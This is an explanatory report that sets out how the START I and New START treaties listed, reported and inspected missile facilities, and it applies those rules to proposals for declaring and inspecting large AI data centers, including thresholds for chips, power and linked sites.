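# Notice of new, converted and closed facilities: the START I and New START rules and their use for AI compute sites

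## The two treaties, their declared facilities and AI compute sites

The START I and New START treaties limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia (at first the Soviet Union). The two governments signed START I on July 31, 1991. It entered into force in December 1994 and expired on December 5, 2009. They signed its replacement, New START, on April 8, 2010, and it was in force from February 5, 2011, until February 5, 2026. Both treaties also required each side to list the places where it made, kept, repaired and tested these weapons, and to tell the other side when such a place opened, changed function or closed. Researchers have since proposed that governments make similar declarations about the large data centers that train and run advanced AI. The history of the two treaties shows how rivals handled that kind of reporting for most of three decades.

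### What the treaties limited, and why they listed places

Both treaties covered intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs, which are fired from underground silos or mobile launchers), submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and heavy bombers. START I allowed each side 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, to be reached over seven years. This was a deep cut from September 1990, when the United States had 10,563 warheads and the Soviet Union 10,271 under the counting rules that the US government explained in its *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*. New START lowered the limits to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 warheads. It also limited launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not, to 800, so that neither side could keep a large reserve of empty launchers that it could fill quickly. No treaty limits apply today. Russia suspended its participation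 in New START in 2023, and the treaty later lapsed without a successor, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). In November 2026, Russia's deputy foreign minister saw no grounds for formal talks, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

Enforcing a cap on missiles requires an accurate count, and nobody can count missiles across eleven time zones without knowing where to look. The negotiators therefore tied the weapons to places. START I confined deployed silos to listed ICBM bases. Road-mobile launchers had home areas of at most five square kilometers, with no more than ten launchers in each. Test ranges, which could lawfully hold many spare missiles, had to be at least 100 kilometers from ICBM bases so that the spares could not be used for a quick reload. Under these rules, an analyst who found a single deployed silo outside a listed base had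 found a violation, without needing to count anything else.

Even so, a satellite photograph of a silo with its lid shut does not show whether there is a missile inside. START I therefore counted every deployed launcher as full, even if the crew had taken the missile out, and counted every missile of a given type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. Under these rules, the last START I data exchange, in July 2009, listed more than 5,900 deployed US warheads, while the Pentagon's own figure was below 2,200, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). New START counted the warheads mounted on missiles and treated an emptied silo as non-deployed, which made its totals more accurate but also more dependent on each side reporting every change.

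A site on the list was a declared facility. START I's definition of "facility" covered nineteen kinds of place, including submarine bases, repair shops, training grounds, test ranges and static displays. Some listed places were not open to inspection, such as space launch facilities. The negotiators also left out some obvious sites, including naval shipyards, which they kept outside the treaty by listing submarines under overhaul at their home bases. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding* gives two reasons: a shipyard could not adequately protect sensitive equipment during an inspection, and satellites could generally keep track of submarines. By the Union of Concerned Scientists' count, US inspectors had around 70 facilities to inspect in Russia and other former Soviet states under START I, and 35 in Russia under New START.

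### Database, notifications, inspections and satellites

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), each side collected most of its information about the other with its own satellites and remote sensors, which arms control treaties call "national technical means." Under both treaties, the parties promised not to blind or jam each other's systems or hide weapons from them, with an exception for ordinary cover at ICBM bases. START I also let each side ask the other to display certain weapons up to seven times a year. Within twelve hours, the other side had to open the roofs of its mobile-launcher shelters, or tow its bombers out of their hangars, and leave the weapons in view.

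The database recorded the numbers, types, locations and technical characteristics of the weapons, which analysts could compare with the pictures. Each side declared its own entries, and with a few marked exceptions, the other side did not accept them as true by receiving them. The US government wanted this arrangement so that nobody could dismiss a later challenge by saying both sides had already "agreed" the figure.

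Notifications kept the database current. A notification was a formatted message that one party had to send the other about a listed event, and START I had ten categories of them, from missile movements to flight tests. The US *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications* gives them two purposes, which are to help the receiving side understand activities as its satellites detect them and to help it prepare inspections. If a satellite photographed missile canisters on railcars outside a known depot, an analyst without a notice would have to guess whether this was maintenance, a relocation or the start of a build-up. A START I notice of a missile's transit gave the number and type of missiles, the facilities they left and reached, the dates and the mode of transport, so the analyst had a specific claim to check.

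Inspectors then checked a sample of these claims on site. START I had twelve kinds of inspection by the US government's count, which includes visits tied to exhibitions of weapons, and allowed 28 short-notice visits a year. New START had two kinds and allowed 18 visits a year. Type One inspections took place at operating bases, and Type Two at storage, repair, test and training sites and at facilities no longer on the list. Eighteen visits could not cover 35 facilities in a year, but the host did not know which ones the inspectors would choose. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has regarded a treaty as effectively verifiable if it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. One hidden missile among hundreds would probably not be militarily significant, but one hidden data center might be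 if it were large enough to train a leading AI model.

The four elements could partly replace one another, as the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk shows. Under START I, American monitors watched the plant permanently. Russia refused to readmit them under New START and agreed instead to give notice 48 hours before any missile left the plant, so that the United States had time to point its satellites. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which favored the treaty, judged that this notice, together with serial numbers on every missile and inspections at the bases, would expose any militarily significant breach. That may well be right, though the new arrangement relied more on Russian honesty than the old one did. If a missile left without notice, the United States would have found out only if a satellite happened to be overhead or an inspector later found a serial number that was not in the database.

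### One depot from listing to closure

Suppose a country plans to use a depot to store spare missiles under START I. Before the depot takes on this role, the country notifies the other side and provides the coordinates and a site diagram. The depot is entered in the database with the number and type of missiles it holds, and inspectors may come to check the entry. After that, each movement of missiles in or out has its own notice, and at set intervals the country restates the depot's holdings in a full update of the database, called a data update. Inspectors can come at short notice to check the latest figures. When the country eventually removes the last missile, it reports the depot "eliminated", which means it no longer counts as a facility under the treaty. Inspectors may visit to confirm this, and the depot moves to a separate list. Missiles may still pass through, but the country can't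 keep any there unless it first declares the depot again as a new facility, and inspectors retain the right to return and check.

Both treaties let the parties modernize and replace their forces without asking permission, in any way the text did not forbid. If one side fielded a new kind of weapon and the other protested that the treaty covered it, the first had to try to settle the matter in a joint commission, but it could go on deploying in the meantime. START I stated explicitly where consent was required. For example, a single-warhead missile that its owner had not declared as a mobile type could go onto mobile launchers only if both sides agreed, and the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text* calls this a veto. A notification rule for data centers would differ from a licensing scheme in the same way, because a company would still decide for itself whether to build, though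 others would know about it and might gain a right to inspect.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

The notices went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in September 1987, before either treaty was signed. One was in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet Ministry of Defense. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, trace the idea to a working group under Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner. The senators had wanted the centers to help manage crises and host discussions of nuclear doctrine, but the two governments settled for a secure line that carried the messages their agreements required.

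The centers were well suited to this narrow job. In the American one, staff work around the clock, translate incoming messages at once and pass them to the agencies that need them. Operators at both ends test the line every two hours. The formats are fixed in advance and the messages are in effect preauthorized, so no senior official has to decide each time whether to make contact. According to figures from the US center's director, the centers exchanged roughly 1,700 to 2,400 New START messages a year from 2017 to 2022, or about five to seven a day. Gottemoeller, who led the US team that negotiated New START, and Zhukov concede that such volumes do not prove that the centers made war less likely. The volumes do suggest that reporting had become routine, and the line stayed open even after Russia suspended the treaty.

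The best argument for the system is a near-disaster that happened outside it. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the message never reached the officers who watched Russia's early-warning radars. When the rocket appeared, President Boris Yeltsin put his nuclear forces on high alert. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian center would have reached the right people. Nobody can prove that, but the Norwegians' notice failed because the ministry had no working link to the radar officers.

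### What a compute site consists of

A compute site is a data center, or a campus of them, with enough AI chips to fall under a declaration rule. It starts as land and a grid connection, which includes a high-voltage line, a substation and transformers. Some sites also have gas turbines. The building and cooling plant come next. The building has long halls for racks of servers, and the cooling plant may include chillers, outdoor fans or towers, and pipes that carry liquid to the chips. Most of the chips are graphics processing units or similar accelerators, which carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Cables and switches join them into one machine, and fiber lines connect the site to outside networks. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

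A data center's land, substation, building and most of its cooling plant are large, slow to build and easy to photograph from above. The chips and network are indoors, and a company can truck them in or out long after the building is finished. Satellite images would therefore be good evidence that a large data center exists but poor evidence of what it contains. START I could presume that every silo was full because a silo holds one missile, but a data hall holds no standard amount of computing power. It may be half empty, or hold ordinary web servers, or hold chips several times as powerful as last year's.

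AI developers use these sites mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by gradually adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, as software runs through enormous amounts of data or practice tasks. A large training run can use tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips need very fast links because they must keep exchanging results. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. A single request needs only a few chips, so a company can spread inference over many sites, though the total across millions of users is vast. Training and inference now overlap. In reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards good results, much of the computing is inference because the model has to generate its attempts.

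### Where the comparison breaks down

A missile base belongs to the state and has one purpose, so when Moscow declared a base, its officers already knew what was there. A data center usually belongs to a private company, which may rent the halls to a second company, which in turn sells computing time to hundreds of customers. To declare such a site, a government would first have to get information from people who have commercial reasons to say little. START I did extend to private industry in one case, giving Soviet monitors the right to watch the gates of a Thiokol plant in Promontory, Utah, but that plant was building one weapon, the Peacekeeper missile, for one customer.

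Establishing what a site is used for is the harder problem. The treaties' nearest equivalent to a general-purpose chip was the heavy bomber, which can carry nuclear or conventional arms. START I required bombers with different roles to be kept at separate air bases and to have differences that the other side could observe. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that New START still required observable differences but let the two kinds share a base by agreement. AI chips have no such observable differences, because software alone determines what they do. Given a fast enough network, a cluster that answers customers' questions in the afternoon can join a training run that night, using the same chips in the same racks.

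## Deciding which compute sites must be declared

A declaration rule for compute sites needs a physical test that a company can apply to its own buildings and a rival government can check. The rule can't select sites by how they are being used, because the same racks can train a model one day and serve customers the next. The START negotiators had an easier task because they could define the weapons and then list every kind of place that held them.

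### Categories, coordinates and site diagrams

The treaties' facility categories covered a missile's whole life, including production plants, storage depots, operating bases, repair shops, test ranges, training sites, and the places where crews converted or destroyed weapons. A site's category determined what a party had to report about it and whether inspectors could enter. New START kept separate lists of inspectable and non-inspectable facilities. Production plants were non-inspectable, so Russia declared Votkinsk without opening it to inspection. A compute agreement could have a similar list for classified government data centers, whose owners might agree to disclose their location but not to admit foreign inspectors. It would also need a storage category. A warehouse holding 50,000 boxed AI chips draws almost no power, so a rule based on electricity use would not cover it, even though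 the owner could later move the chips into a data center.

Each listed site had a name and coordinates. Under the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU*, a party gave latitude and longitude to the nearest minute, which fixes a place to within about a kilometer, and promised not to publish the other side's figures. If two similar sites stood within a minute of each other, it added seconds. If the other side still could not tell two places apart, it could say so, and the first party had 15 days to clarify. A test range of ten square kilometers or more needed coordinates for points around its edge. Compute sites would often need seconds too, because data centers can stand close together. The research group Epoch AI tracks large AI data centers using satellite images and building permits. Its *Methodology* describes how researchers looking for one of Meta's sites in a business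 park in New Albany, Ohio, also found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

For sites open to inspection, the party also supplied a site diagram, a scale drawing of the roads, entrances, buildings and boundary. The boundary set the limit of inspection and had to enclose every structure the party used for declared weapons. The diagram also had to show any other structure that was intended for those weapons and had enough space and a large enough entrance for them. A party could leave out a large building where it did not intend to keep weapons. The US State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995) makes clear that inspectors could still enter such a building if it was inside the boundary.

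The entrance test worked for missiles because they are long, but it would fail for AI chips because a rack fits through an ordinary loading door. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a single 12-meter container. A compute site's boundary would therefore have to include every building with enough power and cooling to run a rack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking the designs of nuclear plants. Such checks could reveal hidden rooms in a data center.

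Because inspection stopped at the site boundary, START I had rules to prevent a party from putting buildings out of reach by redrawing it. If the new boundary still contained the whole old inspection area, the party only had to give notice. If it excluded some land but no relevant building, both sides had to agree on the new boundary and on how to inspect the excluded part. If it excluded a building shown on the diagram, the owner also had to complete the treaty's closure procedures for that part of the site and say whether it would destroy the building, alter it so that weapons no longer fit, or leave it standing for another use. New buildings inside the boundary did not require a new diagram in advance, because the escorts gave one to the inspectors when they arrived. A similar arrangement would suit AI campuses, which companies often extend one building at a time.

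Even short lists contained mistakes. By December 1995 Russian inspectors had noticed a dummy Poseidon missile that the United States had forgotten to list, though it had stood at the Washington Navy Yard museum since 1980. The United States also redrew its diagram of the Vandenberg test range to bring a launcher inside the inspectable area. Neither case was sinister, but a company with hundreds of server rooms would probably make more such errors.

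### What the AI proposals would list

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, and only four give numerical thresholds. The lowest threshold for monitoring is in a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would require governments to declare every place with a "covered chip cluster," which is any set of AI chips with more computing performance or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if a network joins them to do work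 together. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would qualify even if no cable joined them.

The choice of 16 follows from the draft's limits on training. The draft would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed would take about a week to reach the monitoring line and two years to reach the ban. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. The draft would also forbid governments from spreading chips over so many sites that nobody can monitor them all. Inspectors should be able to reach each site, which might mean that it has to be within 12 hours of an international airport.

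The draft's article on declared sites requires governments to give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and the agreement's technical body must approve the move. It does not require notice of construction, so a company could finish an enormous building before this article required anyone to report it. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, has the same limit of 16 H100-equivalents but no memory test. It lets inspectors watch chip transfers but not approve them.

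MIRI's researchers deliberately put chips first. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers requiring countries to declare every data center above about 5 megawatts. It objects that the rule would cover hundreds or thousands of sites, some of them running classified networks, and that most would contain no AI chips. It cites a 2024 estimate that non-AI work used more than 80 percent of data center power, but that estimate predates most of today's largest AI sites. MIRI's *Summary* of the work adds that the chip supply chain has only a few bottlenecks to guard. These are fair objections to listing every data center, but they are much weaker against a rule that covers only data centers with AI chips. A list of sites would also show satellite analysts where to look, which a chip registry would not. Scher and colleagues seem to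 accept some of this. They sketch six stages by which governments might reach a full agreement and go beyond it. In the second, the United States and China exchange yearly confidential disclosures that include the locations and capacities of data centers, which is closer to START than anything in the main draft.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes pessimistically that developers will be able to split training across distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. Rules on AI development would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones. This is a reason to set a low threshold, but the report does not specify one, and Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison lists no size limit for the report. Its main focus is proving what chips have computed, partly with special hardware inside data centers.

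*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that rival states deter one another from destabilizing AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. It recommends building large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. It also recommends letting states demand inspections, so that they need not rely on spying to judge whether a project justifies an attack. A list of declared sites would fit this plan, though a nervous government might see it as a list of targets. START I's coordinates had the same drawback, but those for silos were accurate only to the nearest minute. That is too coarse for attacking a hardened structure, but a data center is much easier to damage.

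### Chips, performance, power or use

Chips are easy to count, but a limit on their number counts a 2022 chip the same as its much faster successor. Measuring in H100-equivalents corrects for this, although people calculate them differently. Scher and colleagues use the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers, about 989 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI uses its speed with 8-bit numbers, which is twice as high. A newer chip whose speed more than doubles between 16-bit and 8-bit numbers would count as more H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's measure than on Scher and colleagues', so an agreement would have to specify the number format.

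Electrical power is easier for outsiders to estimate, because they can count the fans and cooling units in a satellite image. Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 20 MW site from a 100 MW one, but not to challenge a company that declares 90 MW when the threshold is 100 MW. An agreement would also have to specify whether the threshold applies to IT power, which is the capacity that serves the computing equipment, or to the power of the whole facility, which is 20 to 50 percent higher because of cooling and other overhead.

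Power and performance can also rank sites differently. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle at 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW but 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. A sensible rule would probably require a declaration when a site exceeds a threshold for either measure.

A site's use is the least reliable test of whether it must be declared. A rule that covered only training sites would give every owner a reason to say its site serves customers, and nothing about the building would show otherwise. It makes more sense to list sites by size and then have owners report what each one is used for.

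### From 16 chips to a gigawatt

The five largest sites by IT power in Epoch AI's data have a combined 4,419 MW and about 4.85 million H100-equivalents. The table uses their average of roughly 1,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, though individual sites range from about 790 to 1,240. The training times are based on chips running at half their peak 8-bit speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, and on the whole site working on a single run. The site counts are rough estimates.

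| Threshold | IT power | H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations | AI sites above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 15 kW | 16 | 2 years | Tens of thousands |
| 10 MW | 10 MW | 11,000 | 1 day | Several hundred |
| 100 MW | 100 MW | 110,000 | 2.5 hours | 50 to 150 |
| 1 GW | 1,000 MW | 1.1 million | 15 minutes | 2 known |

The two sites above a gigawatt are New Carlisle and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists five sites that should pass 1.5 GW by 2028.

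The estimate for 100 MW starts from the 99 sites in Epoch AI's list, which total 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI generally includes a US site if it is expected to reach about 100 MW when complete, and it uses a lower threshold abroad. Many of the 99 sites are unfinished, so perhaps half are above 100 MW today. Epoch AI estimates that its list contains 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30 to 79 percent), and the sites it has missed are probably smaller.

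If the missing capacity is about 18 GW and is mostly in sites of 30 to 60 MW, there are another 300 to 600 sites above 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 study that estimated there were 335 to 1,325 data centers of every kind above that size and described the estimate as probably too low. The same study put the number above 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, at 10,000 to 30,000. Many of those have no AI chips, but a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would also cover university laboratories and start-ups with only a few servers. The figure in the row for that limit could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

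A 100 MW threshold would produce a list of roughly the size that US inspectors handled under START I, while a limit of 16 chips would need an agency more like a tax authority. But a 10 MW site could break MIRI's proposed training ban in about a day, so a ban that strict can't rely on a list of large sites. If two governments only want to know where each other's biggest models come from, 10 MW looks like a reasonable place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably identify data centers down to about that size, though they acknowledge that the figure rests on a single open-source study. Below about 10 MW, a data center's cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or a hotel's.

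Any fixed threshold will soon be outdated. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest was Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. At today's average efficiency, a company could match that capacity with about 73 MW and stay under a 100 MW threshold. As chips improve, more computing will fit under a power threshold, and more ordinary sites will exceed a performance threshold. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their technical body change the cluster limit immediately if delay posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless approved by the agreement's council, where the United States and China would each hold a veto. Some quick procedure like this seems necessary, because capacity could double several times before a treaty was amended.

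### Campuses, shared buildings and linked sites

A rule that counted each building separately would miss a company that built eight 9 MW halls side by side. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. It does not matter whether a network connects them. A rule based only on distance would merge the Meta, Amazon and Microsoft sites in New Albany, while one based only on ownership would count all of Amazon's data centers as a single site. The rule would also have to treat subsidiaries as part of their parent company, because otherwise a company could register each hall to a different subsidiary.

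START I had a good format for sites with several parts. A training site with separate areas had one reference point for the whole site and another for each area, or perimeter coordinates if the area was large. The site diagram showed the main roads between them. An ICBM base had one entry even though its silos were spread across the countryside. A data center campus could also have one entry, with a line for each building, so that a new building would change the entry without creating a new site.

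A shared building's total AI capacity should decide whether it goes on the list, because counting each tenant separately could leave out large sites. If six tenants each run 4 MW of AI chips in one building, none of them reaches 10 MW, but the building holds 24 MW. The entry could then give each tenant's share, though the shares may be difficult to collect. Epoch AI's researchers often cannot find out who uses a data center or how much of it, because cloud companies and AI developers keep their contracts secret. Ownership does not reliably show who uses a site, either. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

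Many buildings also mix AI chips with ordinary servers. Scher and colleagues ask governments to avoid this, but they concede that the practice is common and that ending it might not be worth the trouble. One possible compromise follows START I's boundary rules. An owner could remove a hall of web servers from the inspectable area once both sides had agreed on the new boundary and inspectors had seen the hall. The hall would need its own walls and power supply, since otherwise the owner could move AI racks back in soon after the inspection.

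Linked sites are the hardest case, because a developer might train one model across many clusters that are each too small to declare. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers whether governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters or lower the size limit, though the latter would make monitoring harder and more intrusive. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites, but a competent adversary might disguise it. The memory cap explains the second half of MIRI's definition. When the links between sites are slow, each site usually has to hold its own copy of the model, so limiting each site's memory limits the model's size. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to store about 640 billion parameters at two bytes each, but training takes several times more memory per parameter.

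MIRI's other test, a link speed of 25 gigabits per second, could turn a large company's whole cloud network into one "cluster" if read literally, because connections between its data centers are commonly much faster than that. This would do little harm as long as every location stayed on the list. For sites above the threshold, each entry could also name the other declared sites to which it has fast connections, much as START I's diagrams showed the roads between the parts of a base. A rival could then add up the capacity available for a single training run. A list of sites would not help with clusters below the threshold, so governments would have to rely on tracking the chips.

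## Making the first declaration, checking it and keeping it current

Once two governments have agreed which sites to list, each has to state what every one of its sites holds on a particular day. Using the same day for every site matters more for AI chips than it did for missiles, because a busy data center's stock can change every week. If one site counts on Monday and another on Friday, a truckload of chips moved between them may be counted twice or not at all. START I avoided this problem by using a single date for everything.

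### The first figures

Long before START I took effect, the two governments exchanged a full set of figures describing their forces on September 1, 1990, which went into a memorandum attached to the treaty. When the treaty entered into force on December 5, 1994, each side had 30 days to replace them with figures for that date. The memorandum had no category for serial numbers, so each side sent those of its mobile missiles in a separate notice, along with each missile's location. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, if a missile was in transit that day, the notice had to identify its destination. A chip declaration would need the same rule for servers being moved by truck.

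Inspectors also had to know what they were counting, so each side displayed one missile of every type and variant for the other to measure, and did the same with its bombers. These exhibitions took place between September 1991 and February 1992, almost three years before the treaty took effect. At later inspections, a measurement could differ from the declared figure by up to 3 percent, to allow for manufacturing variation and the difficulty of measuring a missile in the field. The treaty had no similar allowance for the number of missiles.

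### The 1995 baseline round

Inspectors checked the first declaration on site through baseline data inspections. The treaty originally scheduled these for days 45 to 165 after entry into force, or January 19 to May 19, 1995. On February 3, after that 120-day window had opened, the parties moved it to days 85 to 205 through the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Agreement Number 28* (1995). The inspections ran from March 1 to June 28. The agreement's only stated purpose was to improve the "viability and effectiveness" of the inspection rules. Perhaps the parties wanted longer to study the new figures, which had arrived only in January.

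The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* gave sites little warning of an inspection. The inspecting side gave at least 16 hours' notice that a team would land at a particular airport, without naming the site to be inspected. The team leader named the site between 4 and 48 hours after the planned arrival, and the host then had nine hours to get the team there. Starting one hour after the time set for naming the site, nothing large enough to be a missile or contain one could leave.

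At the site, an escort told the inspectors how many missiles of each type were present and gave them a diagram of where they were. Up to ten inspectors checked these figures. They could also look inside any other building or container big enough to hold a missile, unless the host had another agreed way of showing that it held none. Mobile launchers had 18 hours to return to base and bombers had 20, with exceptions for breakdowns and similar problems. Most inspections had to finish within 24 hours, but a baseline inspection could take as long as needed.

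Brigadier General Gregory Govan, head of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, called the round a "100 percent inventory" a week before it began. He compared it to establishing the balance in a checkbook before adding, subtracting and spot-checking during the year. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1995) contains his remarks and a plan to visit 65 locations in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

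In *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, Willford (1997) counts 73 American inspections in the former Soviet Union and 36 inspections in the United States by the other side. The total probably exceeded Govan's 65 because the treaty treated some facilities at the same location as separate inspection sites. The first American team went to a bomber base at Priluki, Ukraine, on March 2, and the last finished at Khmelnytskyi, also in Ukraine, on June 21. American teams could conduct up to ten baseline and new facility inspections at once, each at a different site. The two sides postponed one inspection because of the fighting in Chechnya and completed the rest on time.

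It is harder to establish how many wrong entries the inspectors found, because the governments kept the inspection results to themselves. The mistakes that became public were minor, like the dummy missile that the United States had forgotten at a museum. The round of inspections still showed that rivals could check more than 100 military sites in four months without a serious breakdown.

But they had practiced a great deal. The American agency held its fifth round of mock inspections in 1994, and officials from the other four countries came to watch one at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota. By the end of 1996 the agency employed more than 840 people, though it also handled several other treaties.

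### Why New START had no baseline round

Under New START, each side had to send its first database within 45 days of entry into force, and inspections could begin on day 60, according to Defence IQ's *Arms Control and International Security*. Those dates were March 22 and April 6, 2011. New START had no separate baseline round because the United States already had baseline data from its START I inspections, as the Union of Concerned Scientists explained. Inspectors could check the new figures during ordinary visits.

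This shortcut had a small drawback. START I's inspections ended when it expired in December 2009, so for 16 months neither side could send inspectors to check what had changed. The gap probably did little harm, because missile forces change slowly and both sides could still watch by satellite. The same gap would be much more serious for compute, because the capacity of the largest data center has been doubling every seven months. Parties reviving an AI agreement after a year's lapse would be wise to do a new baseline.

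### Six-month updates and five-day notices

The first declaration started to go out of date as soon as a missile moved. START I therefore required a complete update every six months and separate notice of most changes in between. The first six-month period ran from January 1 to June 30, 1995, ending two days after the baseline round. Each side then had 30 days to send figures for every category in the database, accurate as of the last day of the period.

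Between updates, a party had to report a change within five days unless another rule already covered it. The notice gave the number and type of the weapons affected, where they were and when the change happened. If a missile was lost in an accident, the party also had to report the circumstances if it knew them, and if a missile was damaged beyond repair, the party had to describe how. One event needed only one notice, even if it changed a dozen figures, so moving a few missiles did not require several notices about the same missiles.

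The parties also told each other once a year how they expected their deployed forces to change. President George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed to exchange these forecasts at their June 1990 summit. The forecasts were not binding, but if a party later expected to end the year with more weapons of some type than it had forecast, it had to correct the figure at least 30 days before departing from the forecast. A similar arrangement would be useful for data centers, whose owners often order chips long before delivery.

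New START's standard forms made the bookkeeping easier to check. In the formats published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a notice of a change gave both the number of items added or removed and the new total, so the recipient could spot an arithmetic mistake as soon as the message arrived. Each side numbered its messages in sequence each year, so a missing number could point to a lost message. The forms also had a space for the numbers of earlier notices about the same event, and another for remarks.

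The parties tracked missiles almost continuously, but when a crew changed the number of warheads on one, the new figure appeared only in the next six-month update. A change made just after a cutoff date could stay out of the database for about seven months. Inspectors could still learn the current figures during a visit, because the host had to tell them how many warheads each deployed missile at the base carried.

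By February 2023, just before Russia suspended its participation, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 New START notifications and carried out 328 inspections, according to the State Department. These are nearly the final totals. Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year, or 324 for both sides over nine years, so they evidently used almost all of them. For the three years after inspections stopped, the two sides kept exchanging notifications but made no visits to check them.

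### Serial numbers and routine inspections

A host could get identical missiles counted twice by showing inspectors the same ten at one base in March and at another in June. Silo missiles are hard to move quickly, so START I required serial numbers, which it called unique identifiers, mainly for missiles that could go on mobile launchers. Inspectors could read the identifier on such a missile and compare it with the one in the notices. New START extended unique identifiers to all the missiles and bombers it covered. If inspectors then found a missile at the wrong base, they had a record of where it should have been.

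After the baseline round, START I's routine check on the numbers was the data update inspection. Each side could carry out 15 a year, with no more than two at any one facility. This quota also covered visits to a short list of plants where a party might secretly assemble mobile missiles. Each side could also carry out ten inspections a year of the warheads on deployed missiles and three of sites no longer on the active list, for a total of 28.

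A data update inspection was much lighter than a baseline inspection. At a base for road-mobile missiles, baseline inspectors could visit every area where launchers were kept, while data update inspectors had to choose one. Bombers that were away did not have to return for a data update inspection. The inspecting side could conduct only one data update inspection at a time, compared with ten baseline inspections.

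A party could also exempt an air base temporarily. According to the US *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, American negotiators insisted on this after the Gulf War because they did not want inspectors arriving while bombers were preparing for a conventional mission. The United States would have to explain why it was exempting a base, but would not have to describe the operation. AI companies would very likely ask for a similar exemption during an important training run. Granting one freely would be risky because these runs can last for months.

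New START's Type One inspections combined two checks, one of the data for a base and one of the warheads on its missiles. Each side could carry out ten of these a year, plus eight Type Two inspections at other sites. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted each Type One visit as two, which gives the same total as under START I. This is a reasonable measure of the information collected, but the host faced ten fewer surprise visits than under START I. Because the list of Russian facilities had halved, visits per facility still rose from about 0.4 a year to 0.5.

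### A first count of AI chips

Like START I, an AI agreement would have no earlier inspections to rely on. The first declaration would have to list the chips at each site by model and give their serial numbers. The total in H100-equivalents should come last, because a government can check a conversion far more easily if it has the original counts. Before the official count, owners could show inspectors one server of each type, including how many chips it holds and where to find the labels.

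MIRI's researchers suggest that inspectors visit data centers under an arrangement like START's to count chips, look for tampering and install cameras. They think these methods could begin almost immediately with existing technology. That may well be true of counting chips, but arranging access to a rival's largest data centers would take longer.

A full baseline round would be practical if the list covered only sites above 100 MW. The list would have 50 to 150 entries, some of them in the inspecting country, and American teams carried out 73 inspections in 120 days in 1995. A 10 MW threshold could bring in 500 sites or more, which would take over two years to inspect at that pace. By then, many of the first entries would be badly out of date. Governments could add teams, or check every very large site and a random selection of the others.

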